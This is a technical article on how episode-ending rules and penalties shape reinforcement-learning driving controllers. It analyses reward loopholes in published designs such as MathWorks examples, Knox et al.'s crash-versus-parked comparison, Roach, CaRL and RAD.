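The lead car in the example starts at 24 m/s. MathWorks' *Train Hybrid-Action PPO Agent for Path-Following Control* uses a different algorithm on a version of the same task, and there the lead car's speed varies between 24 and 30 m/s, so it never stops. The problem would appear if someone reused the rule in city traffic, where cars routinely stop behind one another.

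### The gap and the lane edge

Suppose a car is travelling at 28 m/s behind a lead car moving at a steady 18 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. With braking limited to 3 m/s², the car needs 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m to match the lead car's speed, or about 21 m if braking also lags by half a second. Once the gap is smaller than that, the car can't brake in time to avoid a collision. The episode still continues until the gap reaches zero, which takes up to 3.3 seconds if the car brakes fully.

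The reward penalizes a short gap before the termination rule ends the episode. At 28 m/s, the safe distance is 49 m. When the gap drops below that, the target speed falls to 18 m/s, so the car loses its speed bonus and receives a penalty of 1 per step for driving 10 m/s over the target. Ignoring the lag, the car therefore starts losing reward about 32 m before braking becomes useless.

That margin shrinks when the lead car is much slower. At the safe distance, a following car doing 28 m/s can brake in time only if the lead car is doing at least about 11 m/s. If the lead car is stationary, the following car would need 131 m. At speeds above about 13 m/s (47 km/h), the following car can't stop behind a stationary car within the safe distance.

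The controller also doesn't observe the distance to the lead car. Its nine observations include its speed, its speed error and six measurements of its position and heading in the lane. The speed error changes when the gap to the lead car crosses the safe distance, so the controller can infer that it is too close and how fast it is closing, but it can't directly observe whether the gap is 40 m or 4 m.

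Moving the gap limit out to the safe distance would end about one episode in twelve immediately, because at the start the gap varies between 31 and 90 m and the safe distance is 35 m. A limit that grows with the closing speed would be closer to the point where control is lost, but the controller would still need to observe the gap to learn the rule well.

The controller reaches the sideways limit much more often. Episodes start up to 0.5 m from the centre with a heading error of up to 0.1 radians, which at 18 m/s means a sideways drift of up to 1.8 m/s. If the car kept its initial drift, about 44% of episodes would end within a second. In the worst start, the car is 0.5 m out and drifting outwards at 1.8 m/s, so it would cross the limit in less than 0.3 seconds. To stop the drift within the remaining half metre, the car has to decelerate sideways at about 3.2 m/s², which is a firm swerve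 but well within what tyres can do on a dry road.

Starting episodes up to 0.5 m from the centre also gives the controller regular practice at steering back from halfway to the limit. The reward itself provides little information about the outer part of the lane, since the deviation penalty at 0.9 m from the centre is only 0.08 per step larger than at 0.1 m. A car that holds 28 m/s at 0.9 m still earns its speed bonus, so its state has a value of about 92. This gives the controller a good incentive to avoid ending the episode, and the centring bonus adds an incentive to move back towards the centre.

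### Two variants with different incentives

The PPO version of the task keeps the same three termination rules but changes the reward. It gives 0.1 for every step and scales down the other terms, so the reward for a perfect step is 0.148 and the termination penalty is 2.83. The penalty now equals the reward for 19 perfect steps instead of three.

The constant bonus has a larger effect, reversing the incentive at the speed floor. At 0.5 m/s, the speed error reduces the reward by only 0.063 per step, so even a slow car that is off centre gains a little reward. Every step at a speed between the floor and the target has a positive reward, so driving on is better than ending the episode, whatever the discount factor.

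MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* leaves out steering and has no termination penalty. An episode ends early only if the car's speed or the gap to the car ahead falls below zero. The car starts at 20 m/s with a target of 30 m/s. Its reward at each step is reduced by the square of its acceleration plus 0.1 times the square of its speed error, and increased by 1 if its speed is within 0.5 m/s of the target.

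Driving on from the start at full acceleration is worth about −250, while ending the episode immediately would be worth zero. On this simple comparison, the controller should end every episode as soon as it can.

But the controller has no quick way to end the episode. There is no lane edge to cross, and braking to a standstill takes almost seven seconds and incurs about 2,400 in penalties for speed error and braking. To hit the lead car, it would first have to accelerate through its target speed, at which point continuing to drive is worthwhile. The published training curve rises from large negative totals to near zero over 500 episodes, which is consistent with a controller that learned to drive.

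A low reward is therefore more dangerous when the agent can easily end the episode. In the path-following task, a car at 18 m/s can leave its lane in under a second by turning the wheel, so an agent early in training can escape a run of negative rewards almost immediately.

### When a crash costs less than leaving the lane

A design can also set a separate termination penalty for each kind of failure. *From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trains a driving system called RAMBLE in CARLA. A collision ends the episode with a penalty of 1 plus the car's speed in m/s. The penalty for leaving the lane by more than 3.5 m is five times the lateral deviation, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 25. The penalty for taking too long to make progress is 10. The printed formula for leaving the lane has no minus sign, but the text calls it a penalty.

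| Speed at impact | Collision penalty | Compared with the other endings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 3 | Less than a third of a timeout |
| 9 m/s (32 km/h) | 10 | Equal to a timeout |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 15 | 5 less than leaving the lane |
| 19 m/s (68 km/h) | 20 | Equal to leaving the lane by 3.5 to 4 m |
| 24 m/s (86 km/h) | 25 | Equal to leaving the lane by 5 m or more |

At normal city speeds, a collision carries a smaller penalty than leaving the lane. If a car at 14 m/s can either hit a stationary vehicle or swerve more than 3.5 m to miss it, the penalty for the collision is smaller by at least 5. If it swerves and still hits something, it receives both penalties, because Li and colleagues allow several termination conditions to apply at once.

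The ordering may be reasonable when there are people on the pavement or oncoming traffic in the next lane. But the collision penalty depends only on speed, so it is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a wall at the same speed.

Li and colleagues also give a completion reward at the end of every episode, equal to the distance travelled divided by 100, plus a quarter of the route completion rate. They don't specify whether that rate is a percentage or a fraction. If it is a percentage, as in their results, each metre of a 1 km route adds 0.035 to the completion reward, and a crash with 200 m to go reduces the reward by 7. If it is a fraction, the same crash reduces the reward by about 2.

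The completion reward therefore increases the return lost when an episode ends with road still to cover. It doesn't change the choice between two failures at the same place, because the car has travelled the same distance in both. The penalty for a 14 m/s collision is still 5 lower than the penalty for leaving the lane at that point.

Whether a car stuck behind an obstacle does better by waiting or by hitting something depends on the reward for each step. As printed, the formula takes the larger of two quantities: the car's combined reward for speed and distance, and the maximum speed. A stationary car would therefore receive at least the maximum speed at every step, before any penalties for straying from its route, so waiting would be far better than hitting something. Li and colleagues probably meant the smaller of the two, which would make the maximum speed a cap.

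Under that reading, a stationary car receives no reward unless the simulator has marked the situation as one that requires stopping. If the simulator doesn't recognise the obstacle, the car can wait for the timeout and receive a penalty of 10, or hit the obstacle at 2 m/s and receive a penalty of 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting leads to a smaller discounted penalty only if the timeout is more than 120 steps away, which is 30 seconds at RAMBLE's four steps a second. A chance that the obstacle will move would also favour waiting.

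The test results give no clear sign that RAMBLE learned to collide rather than leave the road. On 26 CARLA routes, it had 0.43 collisions and left the road 0.06 times per kilometre, a ratio of about seven to one. Li and colleagues ran three systems trained by imitating expert drivers on the same routes, and these had about six to nine collisions for each time they left the road. None of the three had trained with RAMBLE's penalties, so the high ratio probably comes more from the routes than from the penalties. RAMBLE also started from an imitation-trained policy and uses a filter that blocks paths into stationary obstacles, both of which could hide the effect of the penalties.

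Red lights are a clearer case. RAMBLE ran 1.76 red lights per kilometre, while the three imitation-trained systems each ran at most 0.07. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for running red lights or stop signs. Their termination rules don't cover these violations either.

Like RAMBLE, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalizes leaving the road more than some collisions. It sets penalties of 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. This at least penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle, but a car that must either hit a parked van or leave the road still gets a smaller penalty for hitting the van.

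*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), which trains a controller to recover from a skid, gives the same penalty of 50 for leaving the road, colliding or spinning. The penalties therefore don't directly favour one failure over another. With discounting, however, a later penalty counts for less, and the car keeps collecting its other rewards until it fails.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

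Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of arithmetic to a larger sample. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them, chosen arbitrarily, in detail. Only one of the 10 thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, so they wrote to the other nine research teams for the missing details.

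Four of the 10 designs end an episode when the car leaves its lane or the road, and two when it stops making progress. One of these two exempts cars waiting behind an obstacle or at a red light, which would solve the problem of the stopped lead car in the MathWorks example. None of the 10 ends an episode when the car follows another too closely but doesn't collide.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that stays parked. They assumed that any reasonable person would prefer the parked car. The table gives the undiscounted totals they calculated for nine of the 10 designs. They couldn't calculate totals for the tenth because a collision appeared impossible in it.

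| Task and year of the design | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CARLA benchmark, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving in CARLA after imitation, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Highway, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| CARLA roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA with a motion planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
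| CARLA from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersection with hidden traffic, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In seven of the nine designs, the crash has the higher total. One of the seven is a racing game, which, as Knox and colleagues point out, nobody should judge by the safety standards of real roads. Without it, the crash has the higher total in six of eight designs.

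The collision penalties are small compared with the reward for driving. In the roundabout design, a car at 5 m/s receives a reward of 4.9 every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so about two tenths of a second of driving offsets the penalty. With that design's discount factor of 0.99 per decision, the episode that ends in a crash still has a higher return than staying parked, about 520 compared with about −29.

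For the crowd design, the table uses a corrected crash figure of −2,342. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the speed-dependent part of the collision penalty. The result of their next step matches −2,342, so the error seems to be only in the printed total.

A termination rule can decide the result of the test. For the design that drives from camera images, Knox and colleagues assume that the standstill rule ends a parked car's episode after 10 seconds, when it has earned a reward of 25. Training episodes have no time limit, so without the standstill rule the parked car would keep earning 2.5 per second and overtake the crash total after four minutes.

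The crowd design shows the opposite effect. A parked car there loses 1 unit of reward every second, and Knox and colleagues count its losses only up to a limit of 120 seconds, which the original design doesn't treat as a termination. If the losses continued, they would exceed the crash penalty after about 39 minutes.

Reaching the destination earns the highest total reward in all nine designs, so a controller that can drive safely gets less reward by crashing. The comparison with a parked car matters when the controller can't drive safely, for instance in heavy snow or early in training.

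Knox and colleagues therefore also asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the two options are equal when

value of staying parked = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of a crash

At the intersection, −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.83. At that probability, the car completes about five trips for each crash. Trips are only 20 m long, so this means one crash every 0.11 km. The equivalent figure for the crowd design, the only other design that passed the first test, is one crash every 1.02 km.

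None of the nine designs requires safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious, the crowd design, allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate. The short routes make the comparison less exact, since a car that only crosses intersections or crowds has more chances to crash in each kilometre, but this could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

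One practical argument for small collision penalties is that a large penalty may keep an untrained policy from ever learning to drive, because at its current skill it earns more reward by staying parked. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to the proper level as driving improves. A minimum-speed rule also makes it harder for an untrained policy to stay parked, but as the MathWorks example shows, it can give the policy another way to avoid driving.

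*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the eight checks proposed by Knox and colleagues have to be done by hand. It argues that manually verifying whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a task as complex as driving. It calls for automated checks and suggests generating critical traffic situations as a first step. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to find every loophole, but comparing the rewards for crashing and staying parked takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

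Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of the published controllers. They suspect that designers had already removed them by trial and error. They heard from researchers about the design process for eight papers, and in every case the reward had been adjusted until the controller behaved well. That process can catch a bad incentive only if the controller encounters it during training. In the MathWorks example, the creeping car would go unnoticed as long as the lead car never stopped.

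## Experiments that change the ending rule

An ideal experiment on an ending rule would train the same driving controller with and without the rule, give both versions the same amount of practice, and count their crashes in full-length tests. The published experiments below each do part of this. Most measure how quickly or reliably a controller learns, and few measure how safely it drives afterwards.

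### Four sets of rules on a race track

The most direct comparison for a car dates from 2016. El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist*, trained a controller in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The controller received the car's speed and its position between the track borders, and it set the steering, gear, throttle and brake. They compared four sets of ending rules:

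- no added condition, so that a car that leaves the track or gets stuck loses reward but drives on
- out of track, which ends the episode with a large penalty when the car leaves the track
- stuck, which gives the car about 100 steps to get moving and then ends the episode if its speed falls to 5 km/h
- out of track and stuck together.

Even with no added condition, an episode ended if the car turned sideways across the track.

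El Sallab and colleagues considered the track learned once the car completed ten laps in a single episode. The controller learned fastest with no added termination condition, more slowly with the stuck rule, more slowly still with the out-of-track rule, and slowest with both rules. They concluded that adding termination conditions slows learning.

That conclusion depends on how they measured time. Their predictions are all about the number of episodes a controller needs, and episodes can be far longer under one rule than under another. If an untrained controller leaves the track after five seconds and that ends the episode, 100 episodes give it about eight minutes of practice. If each episode instead continues for three minutes, 100 episodes give it five hours. Suppose the controller with the out-of-track rule needs 1,000 episodes averaging ten seconds, and the one without it needs 100 three-minute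 episodes. The first needs ten times as many episodes but learns in under three hours of driving instead of five. If the published ranking is also based on episodes, counting steps instead could reverse it.

Measuring training in clock hours would create a different bias. El Sallab and colleagues closed and relaunched TORCS whenever an added condition ended an episode, so a strict rule also meant many restarts. Restarts can be much slower in CARLA. *CaRL* reports that one reset can take up to 60 seconds with the standard code of Leaderboard 2.0, a set of driving tests with dangerous traffic situations. A controller that leaves its lane every few seconds could spend most of its training time waiting for the simulator. Early endings save computing time only if a reset takes less time than the driving it replaces. The *CaRL* team rewrote the code partly to avoid slow resets, keeping each copy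 of the simulator in one town so that it did not have to reload the map.

The ten-lap test is also harder to pass under the stricter rules. With no added condition, a car that has a 20% chance of running off the track on each lap but always steers back can finish ten laps in every episode. Under the out-of-track rule, it finishes ten laps in only about 11% of episodes (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Two equally skilled controllers could therefore get different results if they were tested under different rules.

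El Sallab and colleagues expected a car trained with the out-of-track rule to stay on the track in testing, because training had not allowed it to leave. They reported no test of this, so the experiment is evidence about learning speed, not safety. They still saw a reason to add termination conditions despite the slower learning, because a network that trains for a long time without restarts might settle on a poor policy, with the car stuck on or beside the track, and a new episode would move the car somewhere more useful.

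### Robots that learned only with early endings

Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison on simulated robots and got the opposite result. They trained a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid to move forward, with and without the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. During training they removed the usual bonus for staying upright to make total rewards comparable. Both algorithms they tried learned to move forward with the rule, but neither succeeded on any of the three robots without it.

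The difference probably comes from what happens after the violation. A humanoid that falls after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode spends the other 950 on the ground, whereas a racing car that runs onto the grass can return and drive the rest of the track. Ending the episode when the car leaves the track removes that experience, so the controller needs many more starts before it has driven every corner.

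Road driving includes both cases, since a car in a ditch is stuck but a car just outside its lane can steer back. Neither experiment tested different distances, so they don't show where between the lane edge and the ditch a limit starts to lose more experience than it saves.

### Fewer violations, with some loss of reward

Sun and colleagues also measured whether controllers learned to satisfy a constraint, although none of their tasks involves a road. The simplest task is a square maze, 16 units wide, with lava in it. The controller starts in the centre and has 32 steps to reach a target at the right edge. It receives a reward of 30 for every step on the target and loses 0.1 for every other step. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 10.

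The comparison includes ordinary TD3, a common learning algorithm that does not treat constraints specially, and two methods designed for constrained problems. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update to keep the policy's expected violations within a set limit. PPO-Lagrangian raises or lowers the penalty for violations during training. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

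| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
| Early endings with a memory network | 10 | 8 |

In this maze, a controller that wanders for all 32 steps without finding the target loses 3.2 in reward. Walking into the lava carries a penalty of 10, so an untrained controller gains nothing by ending the episode that way. If the penalty had been 1, the value Sun and colleagues used in their other tasks, any controller that had not yet learned to find the target would have done better to step into the lava immediately.

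The winning method differs from the others both in its endings and in having a memory network, which summarizes the last few steps for the controller. Sun and colleagues added the network because early endings confine a learner to a small area around its starting point. In a plot of a randomly moving agent's positions, the agent wanders widely when it can ignore the lava and stays near the centre when lava ends the episode. The memory network is meant to help the controller cope with places it has rarely visited.

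The added memory network makes it hard to tell how much of the success comes from the endings. In a separate test on 16 standard control tasks, it beat ordinary TD3 on 13, so it improves learning in general. Its advantage in the maze was large when every episode started in the centre, where the controller sees only a limited area. Varying the starting positions and speeds might serve the same purpose for a driving controller without a different network.

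Sun and colleagues' other safety tasks allow some violations. In two of them, a simulated point or car moves around a flat area, collecting rewards and avoiding hazards that each add 1 to its cost. The cost limit is 25 per episode for the point and 50 for the car. In the third, a point collects apples and may hit one bomb in every ten episodes on average. The researchers ignored these allowances in training and ended each episode at the first violation. They report that their method best combined high reward and low cost on all three tasks.

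On the car task, they also compared this strict rule with a version that kept the full budget and showed the controller how much of it was left. The strict rule gave a lower cost and a higher reward, even though the controller with a budget has every option the other one has. The controller with a budget also has more to learn, so a strict rule may be easier to learn from even when the task would tolerate a few violations.

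Low costs can be misleading when training episodes end at the first violation, because each episode can record at most one. An episode under CPO can record dozens. The two methods' costs are comparable only when both controllers drive full-length episodes after training.

The conflict between safety and performance is clearest when only the penalty changes. Sun and colleagues trained controllers on the same three tasks with several values of the termination reward. More negative values produced more cautious controllers, with slightly lower costs and returns. This also happened with ordinary TD3, so the memory network does not explain it. In theory, once the penalty is large enough, increasing it does not change the ideal policy. In these experiments, larger penalties kept changing the behaviour, either because the smaller ones were not yet large enough or because trained networks are imperfect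 and are penalised for their occasional mistakes.

### Two treatments of the step limit

A learner can also treat the same ending in different ways. In *Formula RL*, Remonda, Krebs and colleagues (2021) trained racing controllers in TORCS using data such as speed, wheel rotation and distance to the track edges. An episode ended when the car left the track, moved backwards, made slow progress or reached a step limit. They compared two learning targets for the step limit. One treated it as a failure, and the other bootstrapped.

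They trained ten runs of each version on the Michigan Speedway, a roughly oval track that a car can complete without braking. The version that bootstrapped reached a higher maximum reward per episode. All other endings stayed the same, so this is a well-controlled test of the distinction between termination and truncation in a driving task.

Remonda and colleagues call the change essential when episodes last only a few steps, such as when a controller is trained on a single corner. Their simulator runs at five steps a second, so a five-second corner lasts 25 steps. By the earlier calculation for time limits, treating a 25-step limit as a failure cuts the apparent value of steady driving from 100 to about 20.

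Practice on one corner may also teach the car to leave that corner too slowly. Racing drivers want a fast exit because they carry that speed down the following straight. If the episode always ends at the exit and the learner counts no reward after that, exit speed matters only for the last few steps. Bootstrapping adds an estimate of the later reward, but that estimate is reliable only if the controller has also practised on the straight.

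Remonda and colleagues compare the two targets by training reward alone, although elsewhere they list lap times only for cars that finish undamaged. The reward rises with forward speed and falls when the car strays from the reference line, points away from it or hits a wall, so a higher total could come from faster laps, fewer crashes or both. For a road car, a separate count of crashes would be needed to tell whether the correct treatment also makes driving safer.

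### Using the cause of the ending

In most of these designs, the learner receives a signal that the episode has ended and a penalty, but no information about which action would have helped. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) uses the cause of the ending in training. Its controller, Roach, learns to drive in CARLA from a simplified overhead map and then teaches controllers that use a camera.

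A Roach episode has no time limit. When the car reaches its destination, it gets a new one and drives on until it triggers an ending rule. A collision or running a red light or stop sign ends the episode with a penalty that grows with the car's speed. Straying more than 3.5 m from the centre of the route or staying below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds ends it with a penalty of 1.

These rules give a car little incentive to move early in training. On a clear road, the reward for speed is 0 at a standstill and rises to 1 at the target of 6 m/s. The car also loses 0.5 for every metre it is from the route's centre line. At 3 m/s it earns 0.5, but being 1 m off centre cancels that, before any deduction for pointing the wrong way, while a car parked in the centre of its lane earns 0 without taking any risks.

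The standstill rule applies only after 90 seconds, or 900 steps at ten steps a second, which is too late to change this. The controller's input doesn't include how long it has been stationary, so its estimate of the penalty averages over the whole wait. With a discount factor of 0.99, that average is only about 0.1. In the training runs with the standard form of the algorithm, the controller got stuck in a policy of staying still.

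Zhang and colleagues addressed this with what they call an exploration loss. When an episode ends, the algorithm looks up the cause and selects a fixed distribution of actions that might have prevented it. It then pulls the controller's choices towards that distribution over the last 100 steps, or ten seconds, of the episode. The added term in the training objective is

L = 0.05 × KL(π ‖ p)

where π is the controller's distribution of actions, p is the selected distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Training tries to make L small. For all earlier steps, L is zero.

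| Cause of the ending | Direction of the pull |
| --- | --- |
| Collision, red light or stop sign | Towards braking, with no change to steering |
| Standing still too long | Towards accelerating |
| Straying from the route | Towards trying all steering angles equally |

The bias towards braking is moderate. The selected distribution assigns about 82% probability to some degree of braking, and its average is about 43% of full braking. The distribution for a stationary car is the mirror image, with an average of about 43% of full throttle.

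The exploration loss avoids the problem of the distant penalty because it acts directly on the last ten seconds of the wait and does not depend on discounting. A stationary car usually receives much the same observation in the first ten seconds as in the last ten, so encouraging the controller to accelerate at the end should also make it more likely to set off at the beginning.

But the fixed advice will sometimes be wrong. If another vehicle hits the car from behind, the advice to brake makes the same accident more likely. *CaRL* notes that CARLA counts such collisions as the controlled car's fault. A car that waits 90 seconds behind a broken-down lorry gets advice to accelerate, possibly into the lorry, and the collision would then produce advice to brake. The method relies on the ordinary reward to correct advice that doesn't suit the situation, which is presumably why the advice has a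 small weight.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions with and without the exploration loss, and with either a Gaussian or a Beta action distribution. The Gaussian is the usual choice, but it can produce commands beyond the limits of the pedals and steering, which the Beta distribution avoids. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

- Gaussian without the loss: the controller learned to stay still.
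- Gaussian with the loss: training succeeded, but slowly and with large differences between runs.
- Beta without the loss: training was much better, but some runs still collapsed.
- Beta with the loss: training was stable and needed less data.

The final driving tests show no such advantage. In a new town with new weather and dense traffic, the Beta version completed 87% of routes without a collision or getting stuck when trained without the exploration loss, and 83% when trained with it. On a larger set of 76 routes, both versions completed 72%. Zhang and colleagues say the difference between the two versions is not significant.

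The two sets of results are compatible because the driving tests used the best saved controller from all training runs, so a collapsed run had no effect on the score as long as another one succeeded. The exploration loss raised the chance that any given run would produce a working controller, but it did not make the best controller measurably safer. It might be very useful to a team that can train only once, while a team that trains several times and keeps the best controller might do equally well without it.

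### Ending the episode or reducing the reward

*CaRL* later retrained Roach in CARLA on Leaderboard 2.0, where other traffic moves two to three times faster than in the previous version. The first run used Roach's original settings, and the second used settings developed for Atari video games, which leave out the exploration loss. The average driving score rose from 22 to 33. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The result shows that Roach's reward can produce a moving car without the exploration loss. The higher score doesn't establish that the loss was harmful, because several other settings, including the learning rate, changed at the same time.

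That success did not hold when *CaRL* increased the mini-batch, the amount of experience used for each network update, from 256 to 1,024 steps. The score with Roach's reward fell to 2, and on many routes the controller had learned not to drive. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same failure without the exploration loss. Restoring that loss at the larger mini-batch size would be a useful experiment, since it was designed to get a stationary car moving.

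*CaRL* instead replaces the reward. At each step, the car earns the percentage of its route that it has just completed, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for each minor infraction, less any penalty for an ending:

reward = progress × product of factors − T

Major infractions, such as collisions, end the episode. Minor ones only reduce the reward, for as long as they last or for a set time afterwards. These include speeding, uncomfortable driving and a short time to collision (the time before the car would hit something if nothing changed). The time-to-collision penalty is this design's nearest equivalent to a rule about following distance.

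On a 1 km route, 10 m of progress earns 1 point. If speeding multiplied the reward by 0.5, the same 10 m would earn half a point while the car was over the limit. The car could still speed when that was the only way to avoid a crash, because losing half the reward for a few seconds is a small loss compared with losing the reward for the rest of the route. There is good reason to keep the list of events that end an episode short. If harsh braking were on it, the controller would gain nothing by braking hard to avoid a collision, since either would end its reward.

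The factors also have to allow for an untrained controller's mistakes. Such a controller can't avoid jerky driving, so a factor of zero for discomfort would remove all reward from the start and leave it nothing to learn from. Ending episodes for discomfort would have a similar effect by cutting them to a few steps.

Because the factors never turn progress into a negative number, a struggling car has no running losses to escape by swerving off the road.

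*CaRL* compared the new reward with Roach's at both mini-batch sizes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the driving score across five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| *CaRL* | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The simpler reward performed worse with the smaller mini-batch. It gives the controller fewer hints about where and how fast to drive, which makes learning harder. With the larger mini-batch, it performed slightly better than Roach's reward at its best, and its results varied less between runs.

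These figures compare two complete reward designs. Roach also ends episodes for collisions, red lights, missed stop signs, straying from the route and standing still, so the use of endings is not the main difference between the designs. *CaRL* attributes much of the difference in results to the reward that Roach gives at every step. A car waiting at a red light has a desired speed of zero, so it earns the full speed reward while stopped. Some Roach controllers learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red, because waiting at red lights was an easy source of reward. A cleaner test of the ending rules would move a single infraction, such as speeding, from one group to the other and leave everything else unchanged.

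One smaller experiment isolates the effect of the hidden timers. During training, *CaRL* gives the network that estimates value, but not the controller, extra inputs that include the time left before a timeout, the time left before the standstill rule applies, and the remaining length of the route. The average driving score went from 42 to 41 and the share of the route completed from 93% to 94%, both changes well within the variation between runs. The hidden timers seem to have had little effect on this design's performance, perhaps because a car that drives reasonably well seldom gets close to either time limit.

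*CaRL* had to change its reward for nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, because nuPlan episodes always last 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early had no more progress to earn, so it could have driven off the road in the remaining seconds without losing any reward. *CaRL* therefore added a small constant reward for every step survived. Any design that relies on the loss of future reward has the same weakness near the end of a route, unless further reward is still available there.

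The final version in CARLA trained on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as in the comparison above, and reached a driving score of 64. Its pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach, and its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, compared with 2.42. Most of the improvement came with scale. A version with the new reward and only 10 million steps scored 31, no better than Roach's reward at its best. The new reward helped by letting the team use larger mini-batches, and with them far more data, without the controller learning to stand still.

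The low collision rates are notable because the design fails the arithmetic test that Knox and colleagues proposed. A car that crashes halfway along its route earns 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the collision, while a parked car earns nothing. *CaRL* keeps the penalty small so that an untrained car does not lose reward by starting to drive. On a 1 km route, 10 m of progress offsets the penalty. The trained car avoids collisions because each one ends the episode, and the car loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route.

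## Training on recorded traffic, with episodes cut off at a deviation limit

The traffic in CARLA is artificial, so some researchers train their controllers on recordings of real drives instead. In log replay, the controller replaces the human driver of one recorded car, and every other road user repeats its recorded movements whatever the controlled car does. This traffic is realistic only while the controlled car stays near where the human was at the same moment. If the controlled car brakes three seconds before the human did, the car behind doesn't react and drives into it.

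Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Lao Siji* when they adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to NVIDIA's replay simulator AlpaSim. When their car stopped on time but set off again late, a replayed car ran into it from behind. They point out that when the car is in a place the human never reached, the recording describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic.

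The mismatch also occurs when a recorded human path is replayed among simulated cars that react. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other cars respond to the controlled car by a simple car-following rule. *DriveMLP* reports that replaying the human's path in this mode scores 82.0, while its trained controller scores 86.5. The human was presumably responding to the recorded traffic, which behaves differently in this mode.

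Simulated camera images also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Many simulators produce these images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which models a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to the recorded video. The video contains little information about surfaces the cameras didn't record, so the model can't show them accurately. A deviation limit ends the episode before the traffic and the images become too unrealistic to learn from.

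### Four endings in reconstructed streets

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based controller in this kind of simulator. They first taught it to imitate human driving from 2,000 hours of recordings. They then selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high collision risk and built a Gaussian splatting model of each. They used 3,968 of these scenes for reinforcement learning and the other 337 for testing.

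Four events end an episode. Each brings a negative reward and has its own correction, which a separate part of the training objective encourages.

| Ending | Condition | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision with a moving road user | The car overlaps the other road user | Brake if it is ahead, accelerate if it is behind |
| Collision with a static obstacle | The car overlaps the obstacle | Steer away from it |
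| Position deviation | More than 2 m from the human's path | Steer back towards the path |
| Heading deviation | More than 40° from the human's heading | Turn back towards that heading |

Gao and colleagues end the episode immediately because the simulator typically produces noisy sensor data after such an event, which harms training.

The heading limit adds little at higher speeds. At 10 m/s, a car pointing 40° away from the path moves sideways at 6.4 m/s and crosses the 2 m limit in about a third of a second. The heading limit probably matters more in slow traffic and tight turns.

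The position limit measures the car's distance to the nearest point on the human driver's path, regardless of when the human was there. A car that follows the path exactly but lags 50 m behind the human therefore has a deviation of zero, even though the recorded traffic moves as if the car were 50 m further on.

*Lao Siji* reports results that suggest timing matters. Across three trained versions, its controller had 44 at-fault front collisions. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human's timing was known, the controlled car was ahead of the human, with a median lead of two seconds. At 10 m/s, that is 20 m, ten times RAD's position limit. Some of these collisions were probably real mistakes, such as pulling out too early in front of crossing traffic, but a limit on lateral deviation would not have ended any run for being early.

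RAD's rewards also don't encourage the car to move. All four are penalties, so a car that parks on the human's path gets a total of zero, the highest possible, unless a replayed car hits it. The car learns to drive forward through imitation, because the controller starts from an imitation-trained policy and one training step in five still copies human driving. None of the nine published measures records how far the car got, so the results can't show whether it avoided some collisions by driving too slowly. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later added a reward for keeping pace with the human.

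### Telling the controller which way to turn

Like Roach's exploration loss, RAD's directional objectives use the cause of an ending to steer the learner towards actions that might have prevented it. For collisions with moving road users, the extra term is

L = average of Â × f × (P_slower − P_faster)

where

- Â, the advantage, estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the controller expected, counting only this kind of collision
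- f is 1 if the collision is ahead of the car and −1 if it is behind
- P_slower is the total probability that the controller now gives to actions slower than the one it took
- P_faster is the same for faster actions.

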